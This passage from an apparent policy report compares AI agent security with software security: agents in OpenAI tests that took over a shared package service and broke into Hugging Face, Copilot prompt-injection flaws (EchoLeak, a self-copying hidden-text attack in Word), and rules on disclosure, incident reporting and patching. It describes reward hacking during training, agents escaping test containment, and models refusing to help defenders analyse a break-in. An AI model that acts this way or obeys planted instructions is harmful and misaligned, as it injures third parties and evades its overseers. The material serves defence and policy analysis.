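The second lesson, which Williams-King and colleagues draw from malware that hides from analysts, is that a model may behave well in tests and badly in use. In July the models did the opposite, behaving worse in the test than they probably would have in a product. OpenAI later found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym to less than a hundredth of its previous level.

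That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it also shows how much behaviour can depend on the setting. In Irregular's case, the model also appeared to mistake a real website for part of the simulation. A model that can make this mistake is dangerous even if it behaves recklessly only in tests.

The third lesson is that where a failure would be catastrophic, developers need formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. Such a proof might have ruled out some of the flaws that gave agents control of the package service. It probably wouldn't have prevented the message board, because agents could post messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages, and the service wasn't designed to keep users from communicating. Because nobody knows how to specify good aims precisely, formal methods are more promising for containing a model than for ensuring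 that its aims are good.

### Does AI need a security mindset?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a broader case for learning from security in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). The dialogue contrasts two habits of thought. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines particular attacks and blocks each one. For example, they might encrypt a website's password file or restrict access to it in case thieves try to steal it. Someone with a security mindset tries to make the system depend on fewer assumptions. They store the passwords only in scrambled form, so that security depends less on keeping the file secret.

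Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need the second habit even if nobody attacks their systems. A powerful AI system searches through many possible ways to reach its goal, and even if it isn't hostile, it may find a loophole that its designers missed, as an attacker might.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the comparison in a 2023 essay replying to an interview with Yudkowsky. Pope mainly argued that security is unusual because intelligent opponents look for flaws and adapt. If a security measure blocks 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers will soon concentrate on the other 1 per cent. But if a training method gives an AI system good values 99 per cent of the time, Pope considers the problem nearly solved, because no opponent is trying to defeat the method during training. Pope also argued that machine learning is more forgiving than security or rocketry. For example, developers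 can often change parts of a neural network without breaking it.

The events of early July fit Yudkowsky's argument closely. OpenAI found and blocked one route that agents had used to take over the package service, then restarted the tests. This was ordinary paranoia. The tests still depended on the assumption that agents couldn't misuse a shared service, and that assumption failed again within a day or two.

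The evidence from training is more mixed. Pope is right that nobody was trying to sabotage training, and OpenAI traced much of the bad behaviour to rewards that it can change. The large effect of ChatGPT's standard setup also suggests that the agents differed from ordinary attackers, who wouldn't stop because of an added paragraph asking for good behaviour. But when agents found flaws in their training tasks, the process rewarded them for exploiting those flaws, which can have some of the same effects as an adaptive opponent.

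Pope's figure of 99 per cent also looks less reassuring when many agents run at once. If a company runs 20,000 agents and 99 per cent of them would never use a stolen password, the other 200 might, and one would be enough if it shared what it found with the others. This doesn't refute Pope's argument, which was about the chance that training produces a model with good values, not how often copies of one model misbehave. But a low average failure rate can be inadequate when agents learn from one another's failures.

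Separating training a model from containing it makes the dispute easier to settle. Pope's view is more useful for training, where developers can measure bad behaviour, change the rewards and measure again, while Yudkowsky's is more useful for containment, where a capable agent may try many routes and needs only one to work. Yudkowsky would probably object to relying on containment at all, because he has argued elsewhere that developers shouldn't build a system that tries to defeat them and then try to stop it.

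After the break-in, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and removed the package service from its research environment. The isolation of future tests therefore won't depend on OpenAI having found every flaw in the service, as it did after the repair in early July.

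## Can flaws in AI systems be reported and patched like software bugs?

OpenAI could remove the package service because it was ordinary software under the company's control. Many flaws in AI products are in software like this, and the software industry's process for reporting and patching bugs works fairly well for them. The process works badly when the flaw lies in how a model responds to text, because the developer may be able to make the flaw rarer but not remove it.

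### From private report to public patch

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed time. For example, a researcher might discover that anyone can download other customers' invoices from an accounting program. The researcher sends the maker's security team exact steps to reproduce the problem, and the team confirms it. If other companies' products contain the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT, founded after the Morris worm, can contact them all.

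The flaw then gets a CVE identifier, so that everyone knows which flaw is meant. More than 530 organisations can issue these identifiers, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026), and many are companies numbering flaws in their own products. The flaw also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, which helps customers decide what to fix first. When the patch is ready, the maker releases it with a public advisory, and the researcher usually publishes an account of the flaw around the same time.

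This arrangement came out of a long argument. In its early years CERT generally kept flaws secret until the maker had a patch, and some makers took many months. In 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq began publishing flaws in full. Its supporters argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that publicity would push makers to act. Microsoft's Scott Culp called full publication "information anarchy" in 2001 and argued that published exploits had helped the people who wrote worms such as Code Red.

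By then people on both sides were moving towards deadlines. In 2000 rain forest puppy, the hacker who had published an early account of SQL injection, proposed that researchers keep a flaw quiet as long as the software's maker answered promptly and stayed in touch. CERT began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's researchers later helped make 90 days a common limit.

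In a 2010 paper, Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how software makers responded when flaws were made public. Once a flaw was public, a maker that hadn't yet patched it was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is a good argument for a deadline for publication, but it doesn't show that immediate publication is best, since customers are exposed until they install the patch.

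Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports, gave people another reason to cooperate. In 2013 researchers at Berkeley found that about a quarter of the patched flaws they studied in the Chrome and Firefox browsers had been reported through bounty programs. Each browser's maker had spent less than $600,000 on bounties over three years.

Researchers also wanted legal protection, because probing someone else's software can break hacking or copyright laws. Many companies now offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow stated rules. AI researchers also worry that a company may close their accounts for running tests that reveal a model's flaws. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and co-authors asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith.

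### EchoLeak

Reporting and patching worked, though slowly, for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot could leak the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

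The security company Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) and press reports. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June, when the flaw also appeared in the CVE catalogue. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

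Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, thought the repair had taken unusually long. He said it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain such a new kind of flaw to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Aim waited for the full fix before publishing.

EchoLeak required the model to follow instructions in a stranger's email and the software around the model to let the data out. Ordinary code can block a particular route for leaking data, and Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft (2025) says its general approach to prompt injection also combines defences that only make attacks less likely with fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data.

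The CVE entry therefore records a real fix, but the fix did not remove Copilot's tendency to treat an email as an instruction, and researchers later found other ways to exploit it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes several more Copilot flaws, which Microsoft also patched and gave a CVE identifier.

### Two failed fixes in Word

Microsoft had less success with a flaw that Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported on 6 March 2026. Hidden text in a Word document could take over Copilot when someone used the document as source material. *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Copilot halved every financial figure in a new report and copied the hidden instructions into it in white, eight-point text. When Copilot drafted another report from that one, it halved the figures and copied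 the instructions again, though the original document was gone.

This is a prompt worm, but a slow one, because each copy depends on a person asking Copilot to draft or edit something.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March and released its first fix on 3 April. The fix blocked the original wording, but Måløy bypassed it with new instructions on 9 April. Microsoft asked for more time, and on 14 July it moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy made the attack work on the even newer GPT-5.6. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) disclosed the flaw on 28 July, 144 days after Måløy reported it and while it was still unfixed.

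| | EchoLeak | Copilot for Word |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | January 2025 | 6 March 2026 |
| First attempted fix | April 2025 | 3 April 2026 |
| Next fix | May 2025, successful | 14 July 2026, unsuccessful |
| CVE identifier | CVE-2025-32711 | None found at publication |
| Publication | 11 June 2025, after the fix | 28 July 2026, without a fix |
| Known attacks on customers | None | None |

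The fix that worked for EchoLeak has no obvious equivalent here, because no data leaves the company and so there is no route to block. The harm appears in the document the user asked for. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so white text is as legible to the model as black. Microsoft could add a rule that drops text a reader can't see, but an attacker could then put visible instructions deep in a long appendix.

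Måløy withheld the exact wording and argued that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about. That seems right, since further secrecy would have protected customers only if a fix was near. But a deadline can only make a company work faster, and Microsoft had no method that would fix the problem. Customers can't do much either. Måløy advises them to review source documents before using them with Copilot, but readers normally won't see white text on a white page.

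Måløy's other reports that year went better. Hidden instructions in emails could make Copilot in Outlook show the wrong meeting times or put internal material in replies to an attacker. The flaw received a CVE identifier and a fix, though customers have to turn on a setting, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

### A flaw that works one time in twenty

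A maker usually won't fix a bug until its own staff have reproduced it. Most software bugs appear every time someone follows the right steps, but a jailbreak or an injection may work only occasionally. If it works 5 per cent of the time and the company tries it ten times, it will probably see nothing:

```
chance of no success in 10 tries = 0.95^10 ≈ 60%
```

Testing a fix is harder still. If retraining has cut the success rate to 1 per cent, 100 tests will all miss the flaw 37 per cent of the time. A company would need about 300 tests without a success to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, and those tests would cover only the wordings it tried. A useful report of this kind of flaw therefore has to include how many attempts the researcher made and how many succeeded.

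Severity scores fit AI flaws awkwardly too. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which counts as critical, but the US national vulnerability database gave it 7.5, as Matsuoka points out. Both used CVSS, the standard scoring system, which combines how easy an attack is with how much harm it does. Both also described an attack over a network that needs no account and no action by the user. With low complexity, the public formula gives this value for ease of attack:

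```
ease = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89
```

The difference comes from the harm. The formula produces the lower score if the flaw exposes Copilot's data and does nothing else. It produces the higher one if the harm extends to systems beyond Copilot and the attacker can also alter a little data:

```
Copilot only:     3.60 + 3.89           → 7.5
Beyond Copilot:   1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89)  → 9.3
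```

The scorers seem to have disagreed partly about whether an assistant and the files it can read are one system or two. The boundary is often clearer with ordinary software.

CVSS has no setting for a success rate. It rates attack complexity as either low, meaning an attacker can expect repeated success, or high. Choosing high would lower the score from 7.5 to 5.9, but an attacker who can send hundreds of emails may hardly care that most fail.

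A flaw can also look minor until someone combines it with others. In January 2024 a researcher reported a weakness in Copilot, and Microsoft closed the case as low severity the next day. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft opened a new case in February after the researcher demonstrated a complete attack that stole sales data. This happens with ordinary software too, but an AI assistant connected to many other programs offers more combinations.

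### One jailbreak, many companies

When several companies use the same faulty code, one programmer can often write a patch for all of them, but a jailbreak can affect many companies that share no code. CERT/CC warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) of two that worked on several AI services. In one, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then moved the scenario towards forbidden subjects. CERT/CC could warn the companies together, but each had to change its own model or filters.

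A company that hosts its model can update it for every customer at once. But retraining isn't strictly a patch if it only lowers the success rate of attacks, and it can change behaviour that customers rely on.

### What gets a CVE

The CVE catalogue now includes many flaws in AI products but few in the models themselves. NVIDIA defends this division, arguing that CVE identifiers should generally go to applications and frameworks. It considers a model's tendency to memorise data or be manipulated by hostile input to be a statistical property that application designers must allow for.

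NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in a narrow rule, but the rule has a practical basis. Customers use a CVE entry to find out whether their version is affected and which version fixes the flaw. An entry for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot might not contain either piece of information. The argument is weaker for open models, which come in fixed versions that people may run for years.

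OpenAI (2025) issues CVE identifiers for its own products under a policy that excludes jailbreaks and directs reports of them elsewhere. The policy also says that OpenAI generally won't reserve an identifier for a flaw on its own servers. Under that rule, EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would probably not have received identifiers. ShadowLeak allowed a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an attacker. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to Matsuoka. A company that compares AI assistants by counting their CVE entries may therefore penalise the maker that publishes more.

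Prompt injection has had its own category for some time. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 CVE entries in it, the latest from November 2026. An entry from October describes a flaw in GitLab, a service for storing and developing code. GitLab has fixed the flaw, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The 29 entries are a tiny share of all CVE entries, but they exclude prompt injections filed under other categories, such as EchoLeak, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists as command injection.

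The number of ordinary software bugs that AI now finds is a more pressing problem for the people who run the catalogue. Participants at a July 2026 forum complained about duplicate reports, false alarms and flaws made up by AI (CVE Program, 2026). Volunteers who maintain free software had the least capacity to deal with these reports.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find in other people's software. A person would have to validate each finding, and the company would have to supply reproducible evidence. If the software's maker doesn't issue identifiers, the AI company could publish an entry after 72 hours. That gives a volunteer maintainer with a day job very little time, though the company would have to notify the maker before publishing and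 propose a fix where feasible.

### New channels for AI flaws

In April 2023, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET and at Stanford warned that some AI flaws would be hard to patch, but recommended extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT, began this work the same year by founding an AI security incident response team. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, people can report AI flaws to the team through the form that CERT uses for software.

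After about six months, the leaders of an AI security incident response team concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing processes were a sound basis for handling them. They also found AI systems harder to diagnose and lacked good tools for finding flaws. One of the leaders, Lauren McIlvenny, expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team concentrates on defence and national security systems, so its experience may not apply to a consumer chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

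Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies should accept reports about a much wider range of flaws, protect the people who make them and share reports that concern several companies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found them hard to use together. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most systems collected little more than a model's name, although a developer may also need to know the version, the settings and whether the reporter used a website or another company's product.

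The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who discovered a jailbreak that worked on five companies' models might have to fill in five different forms.

FLARE-AI uses a single form with six required fields for reporting flaws in AI systems. The user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could abuse it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The form then creates a report that the user can download or send to chosen developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids creating a single collection of unpatched flaws for attackers to steal.

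Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main AI developers, and had security researchers try early versions of the system with flaws the researchers had already found. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The system should save reporters time and help warn several companies at once. It wouldn't have helped Måløy much, since Microsoft received and understood that report but still couldn't remove the flaw.

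### Borrowing from aviation

Coordinated disclosure also depends on someone finding a flaw before it does much harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm came first, and investigators needed to know what the agents had done and why. The aviation industry has long learned from events like this.

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe near misses and their own mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents using evidence such as flight recorders.

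In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed SAFE, a system for reporting incidents involving AI agents. Members would report an agent that broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, along with some near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would have four business days to file a confidential first report, 30 days to give a public account where appropriate, and 90 days to provide an update on repairs. Members would also preserve records of the agent's prompts, actions and permissions, which an Nvidia executive compared to a flight recorder.

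The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", even if an agent or its operator believed the target was simulated. This is sensible, because the target's owner suffers the same break-in either way, and an agent's intent is hard to establish. Investigators would still want evidence of intent when looking for the cause.

SAFE follows NASA's system but lacks its protection from penalties. A company that reported an incident could be giving evidence to regulators or to people who might sue it. An Nvidia security official told Axios there had been little resistance to the plan, but companies may feel differently when they have an embarrassing incident to report.

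*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter system modelled on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a leading AI system, a company would write a structured argument that the system posed no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened the argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could investigate and require changes at every relevant company.

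The routes suit different events:

| Route | Most suitable for | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | A flaw found before it does harm, with a maker who can fix or reduce it | Often 90 days before publication |
| Confidential reports, as in SAFE | Near misses and agent break-ins from which other companies can learn | Four business days for the first report |
| Compulsory notice, as in Ortega's plan | Events that could threaten national security, where the government may need to act at once | 24 hours |

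OpenAI's discovery on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken control of its package service is a hard case for both incident schemes. If SAFE had existed and had treated this as a near miss, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 9 July, two days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so someone would have had to read it and act very quickly to prevent the attack. Ortega's deadline would have been 6 July, but that plan covers only publicly released systems, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI model.

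## What security rules did past failures produce, and what would they require of AI?

A security rule sets conditions a company must meet before it sells or runs something, so it can require the company to stop. Reporting the takeover of its package service wouldn't have required OpenAI to stop its tests. Most security rules for software followed a particular failure, and the easiest to enforce required a specific, cheap fix that already existed. For AI agents, such fixes exist for the software around the model but not yet for the model itself.

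### Injection flaws and reasonable security

In December 2004 the big card companies merged their security rules into one standard, PCI DSS, for every business that handles card numbers. It is enforced through contracts, so a business that ignores it can be fined or lose the ability to take cards. The standard required programmers to guard against common flaws, including injection. From June 2008 it also required companies to have their web applications reviewed or to put a filter in front of them. Since March 2025 the filter has been mandatory for applications open to the public, although filters alone had a poor record against SQL injection.

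The evidence that the standard worked is weak. In 2008 thieves who had broken in through SQL injection stole card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, a processor that an assessor had passed as compliant. Prosecutors said the thieves took about 130 million card numbers from Heartland and several other companies. A Visa executive said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. But if investigators always find a lapse afterwards, no breach can count as evidence against the standard, and a company that passes its assessment still doesn't know whether it is safe.

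The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approached the same flaw through consumer law. In 2003 it settled with Guess, a clothing company that had promised to protect customers' data but whose website was open to SQL injection. In a 2006 settlement with the payment processor CardSystems, the FTC went further, alleging that failing to use simple, cheap and readily available defences was unfair even if the company had promised nothing.

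A practice is unfair under US law if it is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, they can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the benefits don't outweigh it. Leaving a website open to SQL injection easily meets this test, because parameterised queries prevent the attack at little cost and customers can't inspect the website's code. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could apply the test to poor security. But in 2018 another court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without saying what the laboratory had to do.

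Under CISA's secure by design policy, makers, not users, should remove whole classes of flaw before a product ships. In March 2024, after the MOVEit thefts, CISA and the FBI issued a joint alert asking software companies to review their code for SQL injection. That May, 68 companies signed a pledge to make measurable progress on several such goals within a year. Neither the alert nor the pledge is binding. The number of catalogued SQL injection flaws is growing, but people are also searching harder, so we can't tell from that number whether either one helped.

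All three approaches assume that a flaw is known and fixable. Prompt injection is known, but David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent it completely, and a company could use that as a defence. Whether the defence succeeds depends on how a regulator describes the flaw. Take the bank whose assistant reads payment references and can also send money. The bank can't fix the flaw if the regulator describes it as the risk that the model may obey a stranger, but a separate payment screen would fix it if the regulator describes it as letting a model that reads strangers' text make payments unchecked.

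The second description also passes the test for unfairness. Customers could lose a lot of money, they wouldn't expect a payment reference to contain instructions, and the extra screen costs little. It would also suit the court in the LabMD case, because an order to keep payments out of the model's control is much clearer than one to defend reasonably against prompt injection.

This approach doesn't cover harm done purely in text, such as the report in which Copilot halved every figure. Such harm has no easy fix, so a regulator could do little more than check whether the maker had been honest about the risk. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A company that falsely made that claim would be in much the same position as Guess.

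### The default passwords that Mirai tried

Mirai spread in 2016 by logging in to cameras, routers and video recorders with a built-in list of about 60 default usernames and passwords. Many owners had never changed them, and some devices didn't allow it. That October the infected devices flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach.

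California responded with a law, in effect since January 2020, that requires manufacturers to give connected devices sold in the state reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside the home network meets this requirement if it has a unique password or makes the owner set one before first use. Britain banned universal default passwords from 29 April 2024. It also made companies publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. Companies that break the British rules risk fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

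A unique password stops this kind of attack almost completely. Suppose each camera has a random password of eight lower-case letters and digits, and a worm tries 60 guesses:

```
possible passwords = 36^8 ≈ 2.8 trillion
chance of success  = 60 / 2.8 trillion ≈ 1 in 47 billion
```

An inspector can also check the rule in minutes by unpacking two cameras and comparing their passwords.

The effect of the bans is less clear. They don't affect devices people already owned when the rules began, and sellers of cheap imports on online marketplaces may ignore them. The Kimwolf botnet spread largely through debugging connections that manufacturers had left open, which a ban on default passwords doesn't address. When a rule this narrow closes one route, attackers can move to another.

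The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, products must also have secure default settings and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. The act covers an AI agent sold as an app and any of the maker's servers that the app needs, but generally not a service that people use only through a website.

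The act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A literal reading could rule out any AI agent that reads email, since researchers can still trick every leading model some of the time. But the requirement applies on the basis of the maker's own risk assessment, so a maker could argue that limits on the agent's tools leave nothing serious to exploit. That would be a sensible reading, though it relies heavily on the maker's own assessment.

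### A minimum baseline for agents

ETSI, a European standards body, published TS 104 223, a technical specification for AI security, in 2025 and has since adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. One provision applies least privilege by limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs. David C followed the standard's structure in advising developers to record a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal it before it succeeds.

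Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but covers fewer systems. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, and lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, though the wording is broad enough to include it. Tools that screen job applicants count as high-risk, so Article 15 would apply to the recruiter's CV scorer but not to an ordinary shopping agent. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the supporting standards weren't ready. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as hiring by December 2027 at the latest.

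The US standards agency NIST asked for advice on agent security in January 2026. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues replied for an association of computing researchers in *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (2026). They wrote that existing security frameworks "are not mature enough" for autonomous agents, that it was unclear how a person should delegate credentials to an agent, and that nobody had a way to audit what an agent does. They also thought past experience offered limited guidance.

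Greenstadt and colleagues' most practical suggestion is that NIST turn "human in the loop" into testable practices, because the phrase can describe anything from a careful review to a reflexive click. For coding agents, these practices would include named people responsible for security, points at which a person must approve the agent's work, and a measure of whether the oversight is adequate. One possible measure is the share of deliberately bad changes that reviewers catch.

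The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September, would have NIST write guidelines on tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A short baseline could borrow from the device laws and include only what an outsider can check. The table gives one version.

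| Requirement for an agent | Nearest software rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, outgoing email and deletion stay off until the user turns each one on | Ban on default passwords | Install the agent and look |
| A program outside the model enforces limits on spending and recipients | FTC cases on cheap, available defences | Instruct the agent to exceed a limit |
| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | Payment-card rules on logs | Try to edit the record with the agent's own access |
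| The owner can stop the agent and cancel its credentials at once | None | Stop it in the middle of a task |
| The maker publishes a contact for reports and an end date for support | British device law | Read the maker's website |

None of these requirements depends on how often injections succeed against the model, so the list wouldn't go out of date whenever a better model or attack appeared. The list works least well for coding agents with a command line, which can delete a file or send data in countless ways. For such an agent, the first two rows would probably have to apply to the machine it runs on, for example by blocking the machine's access to most of the internet. Developers who want an agent to install software from anywhere would object, with some reason.

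### Ingredient lists and signed promises

By September 2019 Russian intelligence officers had broken into SolarWinds, a US company whose software helps organisations manage their networks. From March 2020 the company unknowingly sent out updates containing the attackers' malicious code. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into several US government departments.

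The US government responded with software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a program, and attestations, which are signed statements that a supplier follows secure practices. In 2022 the White House told agencies to collect attestations, and the first suppliers had to sign a standard form by June 2024.

An SBOM wouldn't have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders altered the company's own product while it was being built, and the list of components would have looked normal. An SBOM is more useful for a flaw like the one found in December 2021 in Log4j, a free component used in thousands of programs. Many companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. The attestation addressed the SolarWinds attack more directly, since suppliers had to state that they protected the systems on which they built their software, though a supplier can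 sign such a form in good faith and still be wrong.

In January 2026 the White House withdrew the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still choose to use the form or ask for an SBOM in their contracts. The memo offers no evidence that the forms had failed. The process was indeed unproven, but a good policy would also have been unproven after less than two years of signatures. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, will require makers to draw up an SBOM.

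For an AI agent, the list would have to include the model, the standing instructions and every add-on or outside tool. That would help a company find out quickly whether its agents used an add-on that spread a worm. The list wouldn't show how the model behaves, and a hosted model can change overnight without the customer doing anything. Vought addresses a similar problem in a footnote, telling agencies that want an SBOM for a cloud service to ask for one covering the system as it is running.

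### Three days to patch

WannaCry and many later attacks used flaws that already had a patch. In November 2021 CISA began its catalogue of exploited flaws and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline, usually two weeks for new flaws. The order required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise them for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek.

A replacement came on 10 June 2026, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks (CISA, 2026). Agencies now have to check whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them full control. If all four are true, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Federal News Network's *AI directive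 focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three out of four are enough. Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026.

The directive also lets agencies postpone fixing less urgent flaws. At one agency that CISA studied, 1 per cent of flaws needed a fix within three days and about 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures that suggest how hard the directive will be to follow. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. The figures suggest that publishing a list has little effect on organisations that aren't required to act on it. They aren't limited to federal agencies, so they don't show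 that the old deadlines failed. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can patch in three days.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that the directive doesn't address flaws with no patch, as Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* points out. A three-day deadline wouldn't have helped Microsoft remove the flaw in Copilot for Word.

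FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use, has a rule that would suit AI better. It lets providers reduce the risk from a flaw instead of removing the flaw, for example by making it unreachable from the internet. For an agent, that could mean disconnecting the email tool until the developer has a better fix. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. These requirements also take effect on 7 December. Providers that still don't comply after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification, according to FedRAMP (2026). The earlier plan had given them until 2028.

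Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, defended this approach two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. MeriTalk reported him saying that companies without the resources to fix known, exposed flaws so fast "shouldn't be selling" their software "to anyone". His speech was a reaction to the break-in, but FedRAMP had already announced the policy in June. The policy extends the patch deadlines to suppliers, who could lose sales if they miss them, a threat that the 2021 order lacked. Small suppliers may struggle to meet the deadlines, which could leave agencies with fewer products to choose from.

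### Export controls that caught the defenders

The roughly 40 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a list of weapons and sensitive technologies that need an export licence. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software" to the list, because European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The drafters controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technology for developing it. They left out the spyware itself so that carrying an infected phone across a border wouldn't be a crime. But an explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software, even when a researcher was sending it to the company that needed to fix the flaw. Because published information was exempt, a researcher could post an exploit publicly without a licence but might need one to report it privately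 to a foreign company.

The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Security companies said they would need licences to share information among their own offices. The department withdrew the proposal and went back to the other members, who in 2017 exempted flaw reporting and incident response. The US rule took effect in March 2022.

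The controls had some effect on their intended targets. Italy, for example, revoked the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team in 2016. But the spyware trade continued, partly because governments approve exports to customers they consider friendly.

Rules on AI hacking tools could repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because a single model may serve attackers, defenders and people with no interest in security. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis and that a legal technology company sued. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, much sooner than the years it took to repair the Wassenaar rules, but customers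 had no access to the models in the meantime.

Private safeguards can also block defenders by mistake, as Hugging Face's staff found when commercial models refused to help them analyse the July break-in. The lesson from Wassenaar is to arrange exemptions for defenders before an emergency. Exemptions are harder for a model to apply than for an export office, because an attacker can also claim to be an incident responder, so someone has to verify defenders in advance. Even then, volunteers who maintain free software could easily be overlooked.

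### What followed the 2026 incidents

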